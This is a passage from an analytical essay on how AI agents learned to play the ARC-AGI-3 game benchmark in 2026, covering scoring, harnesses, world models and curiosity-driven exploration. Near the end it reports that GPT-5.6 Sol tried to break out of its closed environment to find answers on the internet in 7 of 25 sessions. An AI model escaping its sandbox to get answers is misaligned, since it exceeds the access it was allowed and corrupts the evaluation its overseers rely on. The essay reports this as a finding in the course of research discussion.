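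The score compares an agent's number of actions with that of a good first-time human player. For an agent that never beats this baseline, the score for a game with $n$ levels is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,(h_l / a_l)^2}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}$$

where $a_l$ is the number of actions the agent took on level $l$ and $h_l$ is the human baseline. An unfinished level counts as zero. The baseline comes from the upper-median player among those who finished the level, for example the third best of five. Here is an invented game with five levels.

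| Level | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 4 | 40 | Not finished | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 | 5 |

The weighted sum is 0.25 + 2 + 0.75 = 3, and the weights add up to 15, so the agent scores 20%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human loses three quarters of the credit for a level. The standard is high even for people. OpenAI estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

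Exploratory actions count against the score, so a player who clicks on every tile out of interest will score worse than one who tests only the tiles that might matter. A high score therefore requires well-chosen experiments, and a general preference for novelty could easily lower it.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models scored 0.43% and 0.18% that spring, and examines 160 of their attempts. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve* (Rodionov, 2026) summarises the mistakes: the models noticed what an action did in one place but did not work it into a general rule, mistook a game for a familiar one, or finished an early level without learning anything they could use on the next. These are failures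 of modelling more than of motivation, because the models were trying things out but drawing the wrong conclusions.

ARC Prize reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. OpenAI then looked into why its model had scored so low. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, it discarded the oldest part of the record too. The model could still see recent moves and its own brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations instead of cutting them off, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

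In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9% with a "provider adapter", which also preserves its reasoning between moves. On 96% of levels it used fewer actions than the median human tester, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

ARC Prize released the results of its 2026 competition on December 4. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports them along with the latest scores on the standard harness.

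| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

(ARC Prize lists the 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but it was presumably an adapter.)

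The competition is run separately, on much smaller computers. Entries have nine hours on one graphics card and no network access, so they can't call the largest models. The research company Tufa Labs won with a score of 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed.

### How the models played

ARC Prize highlights that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact symbolic world model. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan moves. For example, a rule might be that the second key moves the blue block one cell to the right unless a wall is in the way. This is a claim about the effect of an intervention, so the model can test it, and possibly refute it, by pressing the key again.

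Some engineers had already made models work this way. Schema, a harness presented by Zeng, Wang and colleagues in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, has a model write each game's mechanism as a program. The model first decides which cells form objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes code that predicts how each action changes the objects, checks the code against the moves made so far, and uses the program to search for a winning plan. Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better score, which raises the average somewhat.

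NVIDIA has built at least two such systems. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) describes one in which the agent must attach a written prediction to every batch of actions, so that each batch is also an experiment. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the public games with this system and 13.3% without it. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) lists results on the public games for another system, AVO. SnipVote's *Nvidia just showed that the harness, not the AI model, is now* (2026) apparently describes the same system, a harness with managed memory and a supervisor, and reports that it raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% matches Opus 5's score on the harder semi-private games, so part of the gain probably comes from the public games being easier.

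Claude Opus 5 did almost as well with very little help. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the developer Jeremy Berman gave the model an ordinary coding environment, a command for making moves and a log of what had happened. He did not ask for a world model in the prompt. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games and wrote 269 programs while playing. It wrote code to read the grid in all 25 games, search functions in 23 and working simulators in 9.

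The competition entries had to manage with weaker models. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. It runs on a compressed version of an open Qwen model. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, hypotheses it has ruled out and scripts it can use again. It has no learned exploration policy, and nobody trained it on the test games. (One of the submissions did switch after six hours to a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which may have affected how it explored.)

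### Notes, programs and logs

To test whether a model needs a simulator of the game to win, Rodionov varied what the agent had to write down. In the simplest version, the agent kept a description of the game in ordinary prose. In the second, it also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. The third added regular prompts to simplify that program. The fourth added tools for replaying every past move in the program, and instructions to correct the program until its predictions matched the recorded grids exactly. In all four versions, the agent could write and run other code at any time. The table shows scores on the 25 public games, and the last two rows come from a later version of the harness.

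| Model and reasoning effort | Prose | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3% | – | – | 99.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0% | – | – | 98.8% |

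Requiring a program alone helped in one of four settings. Checking the program against the record always helped, though it used roughly two to three times as many tokens as prose, by Rodionov's weighted count. A better model or more reasoning usually made a larger difference than any of these requirements. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all 183 levels with only prose notes, using 41% fewer actions than the human baseline.

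The experiment compares forms of world model and has no condition without one. The prose notes were also a model of the game, and Rodionov asked the agent to keep them up to date. However, the results are evidence against the idea that engineers must build the model as a separate component, as in LeCun's design.

Later work suggests the same. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites research in which an agent kept its full history in a searchable log and looked up only what it needed. The agent scored about as well as Schema and another harness built around world models, with 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer billed tokens. Faisal reports that a similar approach by Alexis Fox and co-authors won the competition's prize for papers. This fits Brooks's view, since an agent that can look up what happened needs to store fewer conclusions. But the log records only past events, so the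 agent still needs some way to predict the result of a new move before choosing it.

On the public games, some of the top entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* test their rules in much the same way. Retrodict, which scores 99.9%, requires every proposed rule to reproduce the recorded history before the agent can make another move based on it.

### Entries driven by something like curiosity

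An agent trained with an intrinsic reward won the preview competition that ARC Prize ran on three hidden games in the summer of 2025. The agent, StochasticGoose by Tufa Labs, used a small neural network and reinforcement learning to predict which actions would change the picture. It finished 18 levels and scored 12.58%. Its training signal measured what the agent could affect, regardless of whether that helped it win, so the signal was closer to a drive for control than to a task reward.

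Such a signal helps an agent get past buttons that do nothing, which is useful on a grid with 4,096 cells to click, but it doesn't help the agent choose among the buttons that work. A tile that flips between red and blue with each click keeps changing the picture, so it could occupy the agent for as long as a noisy television would. The second-placed entry, Blind Squirrel, kept a map of the states it had seen and scored 6.71%. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes both entries as exploring as much as possible, hoping to stumble on a winning combination.

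*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) also used a map of visited states, and rules of thumb for choosing which parts of the picture to click on. Its method did much better than the language models of the time. The paper discusses rewards for prediction error as one way to explore, but describes existing methods as fundamentally limited when an agent has only a few attempts to discover the rules.

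By June 2026, Tufa Labs had switched to a pretrained model. Its new entry, The Duck, uses a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters that plays by writing and running Python, though ARC Prize describes it as a successor in spirit to StochasticGoose. The Duck was in first place at the competition's halfway stage. The team credited better base models and the use of images as well as text, and found that hand-made tools hurt performance. Second and third place also went to pretrained models. One of them had a hand-written rule to stop clicking on a type of object that never responded, which did part of what StochasticGoose's network does. None of the three relied on a curiosity reward.

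The scores of 12.58% and 72.56% don't measure exactly how much Tufa Labs gained by switching, because they come from different sets of games and language models improved greatly in the meantime. A more basic problem is that curiosity rewards fit this test badly, because they adjust a policy gradually over many thousands of steps, and in WorldLLM over more than a million. The human baselines for the public games total 17,135 actions over 183 levels, or about 94 per level, and ARC Prize stops an agent that takes five times the baseline. A language model can change its plan after a single surprising move because it can reason about the move without updating its weights.

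This is evidence against training a curious policy from scratch within each game, but much weaker evidence against curiosity in general. For example, an agent could use expected information gain to choose among experiments proposed by a language model. Comparing Frieder's agent with and without such a rule would be far more informative than the current leaderboard.

### What the results do to the premises

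The results count against premise 4. Systems trained first to predict recorded text, and then trained further, learned the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer actions than most people need, without a separate curiosity signal during play. Nobody outside the companies can rule out that a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra was rewarded for exploring during training, but Frieder's agent, which is built on an open model, also did well without a learned exploration policy. The results also count against premise 3, because the goal of winning was enough to lead the systems to run informative experiments.

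Poor memory limited the models for much of the year, because a player that forgets why it pressed a key has to repeat the experiment. Astra gained 37 percentage points from a harness that preserved its reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Sol almost tripled its score on the public games. This fits Nayebi's proof about memory.

The results support premise 2. The most closely studied systems succeeded by forming hypotheses about what each action does, testing them and using them to plan. Opus 5 did this without being asked to build a world model. The surviving part of premise 1 also holds, since all of these systems had to act to learn the rules, however much text they had been trained on.

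Defenders of inner drives can point to cases in which an agent got stuck. In a run that Rodionov had to discard for technical reasons, an agent spent 1,008 actions on a level with a human baseline of 61. Rodionov calls such failures tunnel vision. A later version of the harness counted the actions spent on each level. If the agent lost after too many, the harness prompted it to consider what its world model might be missing. With GPT-5.5, the score rose from 74.8% to 82.0%, although a faster game program may have contributed. The prompt pushes the agent to leave an explanation that has stopped improving, as an internal reward for learning progress would. Dupoux and colleagues' complaint that engineers schedule such switches still applied to this system in the summer of 2026, although stronger models needed the prompt less.

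In Berman's set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7%, and in 7 of 25 sessions it tried to get out of its closed environment to find answers on the internet, 凤凰网 reports. Opus 5 never tried this. Such attempts would be more likely from a system trained to succeed at tasks than from one curious about how the games work, although a curious system might also look up the rules.

### How far the result carries

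These games suit a model that writes programs. Each game is itself a Python program with exact, fixed rules, and nothing changes until the player moves, so a few dozen lines of code can reproduce it perfectly. Nobody can write a program that short for a kitchen where the toaster's lever is wearing out and a cat may walk in. Rodionov leaves open whether the same methods would help in longer, noisier environments. The games also don't test the skills in LeCun's example of learning to drive, where the difficulty lies in perception and movement.

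Training on similar games is another concern. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the public games, so its training data may have included material about them, which makes a near-perfect score on that set weaker evidence than it seems. ARC Prize's concern dates back to its earlier puzzles, on which Gemini 3 used the correct names for colours that the prompt had given only as numbers. This suggests that its training data included many such puzzles. The semi-private games reduce this risk, and Astra's 99.9% comes from those. But a company could still train a model on thousands of invented games in the same style. Chollet's definition would count that practice as experience, whereas the score counts only actions within the game.

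The difference in scores between harnesses makes it harder to say what has reached human level. ARC Prize originally held that a general system should need no special software, and its early tests show why. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in one game with a harness whose builders had worked on three other public games, but in another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. An adapter that keeps a model's own reasoning is less of a special aid than that harness, because it contains no strategy for the games and human players also remember their earlier reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts different settings for different companies as long as they report the settings and the cost clearly.

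For premise 3, the most serious limitation is that the prompt gives the models their goal. ARC Prize's instructions begin, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." Working out what winning consists of is still a real achievement, but the player's reason for doing so comes from outside. In the terms used for the household robot, a model that decides to find out what the third key does has chosen an internal but extrinsic goal. The human testers also had an outside reason, since ARC Prize paid them $5 for each game they solved, on top of a fixed fee. ARC Prize's own wording has shifted toward extrinsic motivation. Its April paper uses the phrase "intrinsic drive", while its September post on Astra describes the same ability as identifying targets "with only sparse rewards".

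To test intrinsic motivation, researchers would have to remove the instruction. They could leave an agent in a game for a few hundred moves without mentioning winning, then set it unexpected tasks, much as Keller and colleagues did with simulated bodies. An agent that explores only on request might make no moves in the first phase, and its perfect score at winning would not predict how well it did in the second.
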